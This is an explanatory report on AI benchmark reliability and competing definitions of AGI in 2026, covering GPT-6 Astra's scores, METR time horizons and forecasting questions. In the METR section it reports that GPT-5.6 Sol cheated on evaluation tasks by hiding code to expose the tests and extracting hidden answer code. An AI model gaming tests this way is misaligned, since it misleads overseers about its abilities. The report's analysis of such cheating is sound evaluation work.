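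Epoch AI's next benchmark suggests that there is still a great deal of mathematics that AI can't do. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, and had to write its proof in Lean so that a computer could check it. Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. The Lean requirement makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would, since one earlier AI proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Even so, Astra solved almost all of one set of research-level problems and very few of this one.

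Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best model's score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best model's, *s*₅, with the gap that chance could produce:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

Here *SE* is the standard error of the difference, which shrinks as a test gets longer. *S* is close to 1 when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart, and Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high saturation. To stop very long tests from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If the top model scores 90 per cent on 400 questions and the fifth scores 88, *S* is 0.96 with the square root and 0.44 with all 400 questions. When they compared the two methods, only 18.3 per cent of benchmarks stayed in the same category,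 although the ranking of benchmarks changed little. The count of 29 is therefore less certain than the finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others.

Akhtar and colleagues don't regard saturation as bad in itself. If a test is valid and covers the whole ability, scores near the maximum mean that models have mastered it. A times-table test that every pupil passes can show that they know their times tables, but not that they have mastered mathematics.

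### What a pass or a fail shows

Leaked answers can make a pass much weaker evidence that a system has an ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a system has the ability. On a sound test, a system with the ability passes 95 per cent of the time and a system without it passes 10 per cent of the time, so a pass raises the evaluator's estimate from 50 to about 90 per cent. If leaked answers let a system without the ability pass 60 per cent of the time, a pass raises the estimate only to about 61 per cent.

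A fail is also weaker evidence when the test is faulty. On the sound test, a fail lowers the estimate to about 5 per cent. If the checks are so faulty that a capable system fails half the time, a fail lowers it only to about 36 per cent. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators who see a score of 0 per cent over many attempts to check whether the task is broken before concluding that the model is incapable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that results depend heavily on the examples and the prompt, which makes it hard to prove that a system can't do something.

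These problems affect thresholds more than rankings. If a faulty question defeats every model, removing it raises all their scores and may leave their order unchanged, as happened with FrontierMath. But a model on 55 per cent could move past a pass mark of 60 without having improved. Wang and colleagues found, however, that removing faulty tasks changed the order of some models.

### Can many flawed tests support one conclusion?

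Defenders of benchmarks can reply that no single test has to be reliable. One may have leaked answers, another a bad marking scheme and a third too few questions, but a system that lacks the ability is unlikely to benefit from all these faults at once. In the example of the leaked test, if an incapable system had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of five tests, it would pass all five only about 8 per cent of the time. Passing all five would raise the evaluator's estimate to about 91 per cent, slightly higher than a single pass on a sound test would.

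This argument is strong if the tests are independent, meaning that a model that passes one because of a flaw in the test is no more likely to pass the others that way. If all five took their questions from the same public websites, a model that had memorized one set would probably have memorized the others, and four more passes would add little evidence. Desai and colleagues' finding about format points to a similar risk, since tests that share a marking method can also share its flaws.

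Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, gives the defenders some support. On a public leaderboard from July 2026, scores on twelve benchmarks were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. One underlying factor accounted for about three-quarters of their common variation, and release date explained about half the variation in that factor. Newer models are more able but have also had more chances to learn from test questions, and either could explain the agreement. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the factor's share of the common variation fell by 14.9 percentage points but remained large.

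Zhu also tested whether benchmarks of paid work, such as GDPval, measure something distinct. These benchmarks didn't form a separate group once he had adjusted for date. But when he left out a work benchmark and predicted models' scores on it, several underlying factors gave slightly better predictions than a single factor, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. He concludes that researchers should use both kinds of check, which is sensible, because either alone would have given a misleadingly simple result.

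Results from many tests are enough to show that the best models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2024, because the models improved at tasks as different as machine-checked proofs, unfamiliar games and freelance projects. The results are much less useful for showing that a system has passed a particular threshold, because errors in the tests affect the scores.

### What would make a threshold trustworthy

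Hiding the tasks is the usual remedy for leaked answers, and it helps. However, Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks became saturated about as much as public ones. This is weak evidence, because their sample included only four private benchmarks. Secrecy also hides mistakes, which is a stronger reason for caution. Epoch kept nearly all of FrontierMath private, and two in five of its problems turned out to need correcting or removing. Independent auditors should therefore see hidden tasks before anyone relies on the scores.

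Unsolved problems give better protection against memorized answers. A model whose training ended before August 2026 can't have learned solutions to the 68 Erdős problems, because no solutions existed. When people publish solutions, Epoch can leave those problems out and compare models on the rest. This method works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as in mathematics. It is harder to apply to medical advice, where a wrong answer may look right for years.

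Outside graders matter because a developer has an interest in how its own system scores. OpenAI recommends trained human reviewers and private tasks written by experts, and gives its own GDPval as an example. When money or safety depends on a threshold, the graders should also be independent of the company whose model they grade. This is hard to arrange, and the company that paid for FrontierMath, for example, also builds models that are tested on it.

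A pass mark is also unreliable when a test has too few questions. Tier 4 has 41 private problems. If the pass mark were 90 per cent, a system that could solve 85 per cent of all such problems would have about a 24 per cent chance of passing by luck. With 400 problems, its chance would be well under 1 per cent.

When a test uses new questions, 90 per cent on this year's set may not be the same achievement as 90 per cent on last year's. The Epoch Capabilities Index compares the difficulty of benchmarks using models that have taken more than one, and evaluators could likewise run the same older models on both sets of questions. If those models score 10 points lower on the new set, it is harder, and the pass mark should fall to match. This works only if the older models haven't learned the old questions, so evaluators would have to keep some of those secret too.

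## GPT-6 Astra under competing definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, OpenAI's president and the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that trained Astra, said that AGI had arrived, and several researchers disagreed. Both sides relied on much the same published scores, so the disagreement shows how much the verdict depends on the definition of AGI. Nobody claimed that Astra had reached the full potential of AI, and OpenAI said it already had a more capable model internally.

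### The claim that AGI was already here

Some researchers thought machines had achieved artificial general intelligence well before Astra. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said so in 2023, and *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026 by Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, made a fuller case. All four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields from philosophy to machine learning.

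Chen and colleagues start from how people judge one another's intelligence. People go by what a colleague says and does, without inspecting her brain, and they grow more confident as she manages harder things. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes the tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues apply to machines in the same way. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading language models had already passed the Turing-test and expert tiers.

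Much of their argument is against requirements for general intelligence that no individual meets. A person can be generally intelligent without knowing everything or mastering every field, and people have false memories just as models invent facts. They also don't require a body, and give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

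Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The two phrases have different histories, so someone could grant that a chatbot has general intelligence in the everyday sense and still deny that it is AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

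The two sides differ on how much memory matters. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues compared to amnesia. Most people would say that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, which supports Chen and colleagues. But that person could not hold down most jobs, so an economic definition gives a different answer.

### What Brockman and Huang said

*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra a "generational leap" at the launch briefing. He suggested that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about this model. His most direct statement, recorded by AGI Society, was "For me personally, I do think we're there." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) also quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing." Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra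 revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim to have built AGI.

According to Ekonomist's *Yeni modeli Astra'yı duyurdu*, a Turkish report that draws on the Guardian, Brockman said that AI models were solving century-old mathematical problems and had become useful in the economy and in private life. He added that Astra could do everything a person can do with a computer. These are reasons to be impressed, but he didn't say what result would have shown that AGI had not arrived.

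In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman praised Turing for replacing an undefined word with an operational definition, and agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history, like saying that a particular phone began the smartphone era. On that reading, the remark isn't a measurement, and only later events could confirm it.

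Jensen Huang of Nvidia was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and that Astra had trained on 100,000 of his company's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). According to Semafor, he had already said in the spring, months before Astra existed, that AGI was here. If he was right then, Astra can't have been the first AGI. Marcus replied to the September post within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). AGI Society examined both executives' statements on 10 September and likewise found that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

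### Two scores on the same games

The most striking evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that players have to work out without instructions. ARC Prize ran the tests itself and published two headline scores for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The tests differed mainly in how much of its earlier thinking Astra could use from one move to the next.

A language model keeps nothing between requests unless the software around it sends the material back. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can write notes and carry them through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's reasoning from earlier requests in a form that outsiders can't read and condenses long histories to fit the model's context limit. Business Standard describes the standard test as stripping out the model's memory after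 every move, which is a slight overstatement because the model keeps its notes.

ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
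| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With notes alone, more reasoning raised the score by 24 points. With its earlier reasoning available, Astra scored about 98 per cent or more at all four settings. More reasoning also lowered the total cost, because Astra needed fewer moves. The shortfall under the Standard harness therefore comes mostly from trouble keeping track, rather than an inability to learn the games. It also doesn't necessarily mean that Astra failed a third of the games, because a system that finished every level but took 26 per cent more moves than the human baseline would also score about 62.7.

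The lower score, from the Standard harness, is the right one for comparing Astra with rival companies' models, because every model plays under the same conditions. The higher score, from the adapter, is the right one for judging whether OpenAI's product can learn these games as efficiently as people, because the human testers also kept their memories between moves. The adapter manages memory and contains no strategy for particular games, unlike the Duke University harness, which researchers had designed around games they had seen.

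Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft OpenAI gave to journalists listed 98.6 per cent, but the live site listed 99.9. Both figures are in ARC Prize's results, for maximum and high effort, so OpenAI may have replaced one setting's score with the higher one. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, blamed shifting figures on "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. The gain was only 1.3 points, but picking the best of several runs always inflates a system's score a little.

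Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, but ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike everyday life, the games are closed and deterministic (the same move in the same position always has the same effect). They also test only a small part of the skills covered by ARC Prize's definition of AGI. Chollet's earlier view that rapid improvement on the games would be real progress is consistent with this, because such improvement can be a good reason to look for AGI without proving that it has been reached.

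### Scores on work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so work tests are more relevant to that definition than games are. According to OpenAI's figures, as listed by AGI Society, Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete multi-step business processes. It scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam. Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

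These are the developer's own numbers, and at least one differs from a result reported elsewhere. Snorkel AI's results for Agents' Last Exam v1.1 give Astra a pass rate of 42.6 per cent, compared with the developer's 59.3 per cent. The two may use different versions or scoring rules, but Astra passes most of the tasks only by the developer's figure.

*OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that OpenAI left GDPval, its broadest test of paid work, out of both the Astra announcement and the accompanying technical document. Live Science reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval, Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did worse than its predecessor on tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly on GDPval, but together with the independent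 result it weakens any claim that Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

The work scores also contradict Brockman's remark that Astra can do everything a person can do with a computer. Faulty tasks may account for some of the 27 points missing from its OSWorld score, as they did in other benchmarks, but probably not all of them.

AGI Society notes that OpenAI's more capable internal model produced the proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it. Producing the proof is therefore evidence about what AI can do, but not about whether Astra is an AGI.

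### Ten tasks and a bet

In his reply to Huang, Marcus pointed to criteria he had set long before Astra. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
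| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
| The most proficient people | write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. As an ordinary wager, those terms would make sense for Brundage only if he were at least 91 per cent sure of winning. Using a completely separate system for each task wouldn't count, though developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree. The judges will ask whether each task was feasible at modest cost, about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one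 person's work, so that AI doesn't fail a task merely because nobody had a commercial reason to try it.

A system can miss two of the ten tasks and still win, but three of them are the prize-worthy book, screenplay and discovery. Even an AI that does the other seven must complete at least one of these, with little or no human involvement. The outcome will probably depend on whether the judges think a machine's novel deserves a Pulitzer or its discovery a Nobel. That is partly a matter of taste, and Marcus and Brundage give the judges broad discretion.

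Astra's results relate to a few of the tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 games resemble the video-game task, although they are much simpler than most commercial games. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to converting proofs, but that task, as later clarified, requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Invented facts remain an obstacle. OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent on its internal tests, down from 12.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Artificial Analysis measured 51 per cent on its own tests, down from 92. Even if each case cited in a legal brief had only a 4.2 per cent chance of being invented, independently of the others, a brief citing 20 cases would be free of invented cases only about 42 per cent of the time.

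The bet is still open. In an early forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning, but that is little guide to his chances after Astra. The judges may take months to decide, so the result may not come until 2028.

Forrester, a research company, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which compares machines with a well-educated adult, but then used tasks that look more like superintelligence. That is a fair description of the hardest tasks, and Marcus and Brundage themselves say that four of the ten push to the limits of the most proficient people. But they meant that success on the tasks would be strong evidence of AGI, not that every AGI must succeed. A system that failed might still be an AGI, so the list can't refute Huang's claim,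 only show what convincing evidence for it would look like.

### One system, thirteen verdicts

The table applies the main definitions to Astra as of late 2026. "Untested" means nobody had published the result the definition requires.

| Definition | Criterion | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | interrogators can't reliably pick out the machine | evidence from earlier GPT models only | untested |
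| Emerging AGI | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of tasks | ChatGPT earned this rating in 2023 | met |
| General intelligence of the kind individuals have | adequate conversation and expert-level problem solving in several fields | weaker models had passed by February 2026, on its proponents' account | met |
| Competent AGI | at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | no agreed list of tasks | untested |
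| Legg's minimal AGI | no failure on thousands of typical tasks, then a long search for one | no published search | untested |
| All the cognitive abilities of the human brain | includes new theories and new forms of art | in October, Hassabis still expected AGI in 2028 or 2029 | not met |
| Scorecard of ten abilities | 100 per cent | latest published score in August was GPT-5's 57 | untested |
| Human level on ARC-AGI-3 | as efficient as the human baseline | 99.9% with OpenAI's context management, 62.7% without | met with it, not met without it |
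| ARC Prize's definition of AGI | learn any human skill as efficiently as a human | games only | untested |
| OpenAI's charter | outperform people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench; 42.6% or 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | not met |
| High-level machine intelligence | every task better and more cheaply than people | many failures on the same work tests | not met |
| Transformative AI | economic growth above 30 per cent a year | no large economy is growing at that rate | not met |
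| Ten-task bet | eight tasks by the end of 2027 | no ruling | untested |

The verdict on OpenAI's charter is the least certain of the "not met" ones, because the scores don't measure how often professionals would fail the same tasks. But the charter requires a system to *outperform* people, and one that can't complete most business processes is unlikely to do that. Astra also doesn't meet the most literal definition of "full potential", the highest ability that any machine could have, because OpenAI had a more capable model.

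Astra clearly changed only one of these verdicts, the one on ARC-AGI-3, where no earlier model had come near the human baseline. Earlier models had already met the lenient definitions, and the definitions that require AI to do every task or transform the economy remained unmet. Most of the untested definitions lie between these extremes, and some of them are among the closest to what people ordinarily mean by human-level intelligence. The executives and their critics were therefore arguing most about the definitions for which they had the least evidence.

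### Facts and definitions

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone could test this, but whether such a weakness matters depends on the definition of AGI. One good example would be enough to show that Astra doesn't meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI. It wouldn't persuade Chen and colleagues, who don't expect a generally intelligent system to be good at everything.

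Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra is an AGI because she thinks no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to judge by. If she is right, Brockman's claim is unsupported, but nobody can show that it is false either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also complained that AGI is "very poorly defined" and an irrelevant marketing term.

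The dispute over the two ARC-AGI-3 scores is hardly about facts, since ARC Prize published both scores and the conditions that produced them. People who quote one score or the other are choosing whether to evaluate a model that can keep only its own notes or a model together with the software its developer supplies. Most definitions of AGI don't specify which of the two they apply to, although they need to.

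How much paid work Astra can do is mainly a factual question, and OpenAI could help answer it by publishing Astra's GDPval results and the details of its tests. People could still disagree about what the charter means by "most" work, but a system that did worse than professionals in most of GDPval's 44 occupations would not meet the charter's definition on any reasonable reading.

By November the debate had moved on to newer models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI that equals most human experts on the majority of the intellectual work people can do at a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. Even so, after trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on projects such as turning a small keyboard into a games console and starting a business, he calls it only "almost" AGI, because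 its uneven abilities still leave it well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Unless Astra was better than this later model, it also fell short of his definition. Legg, too, still treated AGI as a future event in late November.

Mollick's verdict is easier to dispute than Huang's because Mollick stated his definition. A critic can look for experts who do worse than the model on the tasks he tried, or argue that he chose the wrong tasks. Huang's statement includes nothing comparable to check.

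## Why the date is hard to fix

Mollick's definition of AGI is clear enough to debate, but people who accept it could still disagree about the month in which AI first met it. Progress may be so gradual that no month stands out. A different pass mark, or a different way of scoring the same test, can move the date by more than a year. If a standard combines several tests, AI doesn't meet it until it has passed them all, and people may change the standard before then.

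### The paradox of the heap

Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap. Removing one grain from a heap still leaves a heap, so 9,999 grains make one too, and so do 9,998. Repeating this step enough times implies that a single grain is a heap. Historians usually credit this puzzle to the ancient Greek philosopher Eubulides.

The same reasoning applies to a machine that improves gradually. Suppose a developer saves a copy of a model after every hour of training, and each copy can do one more task in 10,000 than the one before. If one copy isn't an AGI, it is hard to believe that the next one is, so no copy is ever an AGI. The same argument, run backwards from a finished AGI, would show that the untrained model was already one. These conclusions contradict each other, so an hour of training must sometimes make the difference, although nobody can say which hour.

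Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong, and their answers have different implications for the date. Timothy Williamson holds that "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can know. If the same is true of "AGI", then AGI arrives on a particular day, but no evidence could show which. Others think truth comes in degrees, so "this system is an AGI" might be 0.6 true. Supervaluationists call a vague statement true only if it is true on every reasonable way of making its words exact. On their view, there can be a period when it is neither true nor false that AGI has arrived.

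The supervaluationist answer is the easiest to turn into dates. Suppose an AI could do 40 per cent of cognitive tasks in January 2025 and gained one percentage point a month. If "most tasks" can reasonably mean anything from 51 to 90 per cent, the AI clearly isn't an AGI before December 2025 and clearly is one from March 2029. In the 39 months between, the answer depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 70 per cent gives an exact date, July 2027, but nobody could justify choosing 70 over 69.

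The arbitrary choice of cut-off matters little here, because moving it by one point changes the date by only a month. If the AI gained one point a year, the same move would change the date by a year. The cut-off matters less when progress is sudden. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose from 0.5 per cent to 62.7 per cent in under six months, so any cut-off between those figures would give a date within the same six months.

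In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI blogger thezvi says that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, has no fixed starting time "at 8:52am on a Tuesday". He still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. People can often agree that something had happened by a certain date even when they can't agree on when it began.

### Moving the bar on time horizons

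METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure of how quickly AI is improving. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and works out how long each task takes them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

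$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

*P* is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is its 50 per cent time horizon, and *b* is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *b* is 1 and *h* is 16 hours. The agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour task, an 80 per cent chance on a four-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a 64-hour task. It would be at least 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

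The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works on it, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An average success rate can also hide differences between tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

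Anyone who wants to use time horizons to date the arrival of AGI has to choose a bar. A working day (8 hours) and a working month (160 hours) both sound reasonable. If the horizon doubles every *D* days, the time it takes to get from one bar to the other is

$$\Delta T = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{h_2}{h_1}\right)$$

The one-month bar is 20 times as long as the one-day bar, a gap of 4.3 doublings. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The two bars are about 1.1 years apart at the faster rate and about 2.3 years apart at the slower rate.

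Small measurement errors also matter. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on earlier models. As the tasks become too easy for the best models, the results depend more on analysts' choices.

Estimates of longer horizons are also less certain, because METR needs some tasks that a model can't do to see where its success falls off. By January METR had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few were left that could show its upper limit. Lee concludes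 that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact.

The largest uncertainty in METR's figures came from cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model hid code in its trial submissions on one task to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and on another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts.

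The estimated date for crossing a 160-hour threshold therefore varies widely. At four months per doubling, a model at 11.3 hours would need about 15 more months to reach it, and one at 71 hours about five. On the most lenient scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed it.

The table converts these uncertainties into time, assuming one doubling every four months, which is close to most estimates for 2026. It also includes the choice of success rate, using figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

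| What varies | Time horizon | Doublings | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bar: a working day or a working month | 8 to 160 hours | 4.3 | 17 months |
| Treatment of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours | at least 4.6 | at least 18 months |
| Statistical uncertainty for Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 | 15 months |
| Success rate of 80 or 50 per cent for Mythos Preview | 4 to at least 16 hours | at least 2 | at least 8 months |
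| METR's correction in March | up to 20 per cent shorter | up to 0.3 | up to 1.3 months |

Some choices may push the date earlier and others later, so these effects don't simply add up. But two people could each pick a defensible option in every row and still get dates more than a year apart.

### Longer tasks and real work

In its February progress report, METR (2026) already called the enlarged collection "nearly saturated". In May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A bar of 160 hours would have been ten times the length METR could reliably measure.

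On 20 November, METR published a newer collection of tasks, including much longer ones and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours at its release in September 2026, a model would reach 160 hours around April 2027 at that rate, or around October 2027 if the horizon doubled every 196 days.

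Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that the METR staff who scored them found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but automatic checking is much harder for work like choosing a research direction. A date based on the time horizon for checkable tasks may therefore fall well before AI can do work that takes judgement to assess.

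Figures from inside the AI companies suggest that the gap is large. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also depends on the type of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run trained models for users.

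Ramez Naam, a critic of short forecasts, calculates time horizons from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he estimates horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, at an 80 per cent success rate. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap would take about 20 months to close.

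Part of this gap comes from how people count the hours. METR times professionals who are new to the project, and someone who already knows it can be up to ten times faster. The same work can therefore count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour on a company's. That would leave Naam a factor of about three or four to explain by the messiness of real work.

The success rate chosen also affects how fast progress seems. A rough fit of METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80 per cent horizon barely changes, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, especially for estimating an 80 per cent horizon from success rates below half. But the fit suggests how Naam can see slow progress in the same data that others cite for rapid gains, because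 agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

### Four tests for one system

Forecasting sites avoid some of this trouble by fixing a set of tests in advance. In January 2020, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asked Metaculus users to forecast when a single system would meet four conditions. On 14 February 2026, Ethan Mollick posted that AI had met three of them, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

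| Condition | Model that reportedly met it |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize | GPT-4.5 |
| Score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | GPT-3 |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school-leavers' exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in the training data | GPT-4 |
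| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play | none |

Three passes didn't settle the question because the fourth was missing and because Mollick named a different model for each condition, whereas the question requires one unified system. That system must also be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem. Later models could probably pass the first three conditions between them, but someone has to test one model on all four and announce the result.

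The condition about training data is especially hard to check. A language model's training data probably includes far more than ten SAT papers, and developers don't publish a list of what it contains. GPT-4's good result is therefore not enough. A model could be excellent at mathematics and still fail because of its training data.

Requiring AI to pass several tests moves the date later, even if everyone agrees that it can pass each one. Suppose forecasters think AI has an even chance of passing each of four tests by the end of 2027. If the four are independent, the chance that it passes all of them by then is one in sixteen. If one breakthrough would deliver all four together, the chance stays at one in two. The real figure should lie between these because the abilities are related. In any case, the date for passing all four can't be earlier than the date for passing the last one.

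The forecast moved later. In a copy from 31 August 2025, Metaculus users' median date was 19 April 2027. By the end of October it was 17 October 2027, and in late July 2026 it was 23 August 2028. This looks odd, since AI made rapid progress in those eleven months.

Most of the shift could come from the passage of time. In August 2025 the forecast put a quarter of the probability on dates before 9 January 2026. When that date passed without a result, that probability had to move to later dates. The new median was then the 62.5th percentile of the old forecast, which lies between the old median of April 2027 and the old upper quartile of June 2030. August 2028 is well within that range. Forecasters may therefore have moved the date only because nobody had passed the tests yet, not because they had become less impressed by AI.

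The game may not be the main obstacle. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allows less than 30 minutes of learning, had an estimate of 29 April 2026, earlier than those medians for the four tests together. This is weak evidence because only 62 people contributed, but it fits the idea that the hard part is finding one system that does everything and someone willing to test it. In their bet, Marcus and Brundage avoided waiting for a test by asking judges whether a task was feasible at modest cost, though this relies more on the judges' opinion.

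### Medals and announcements

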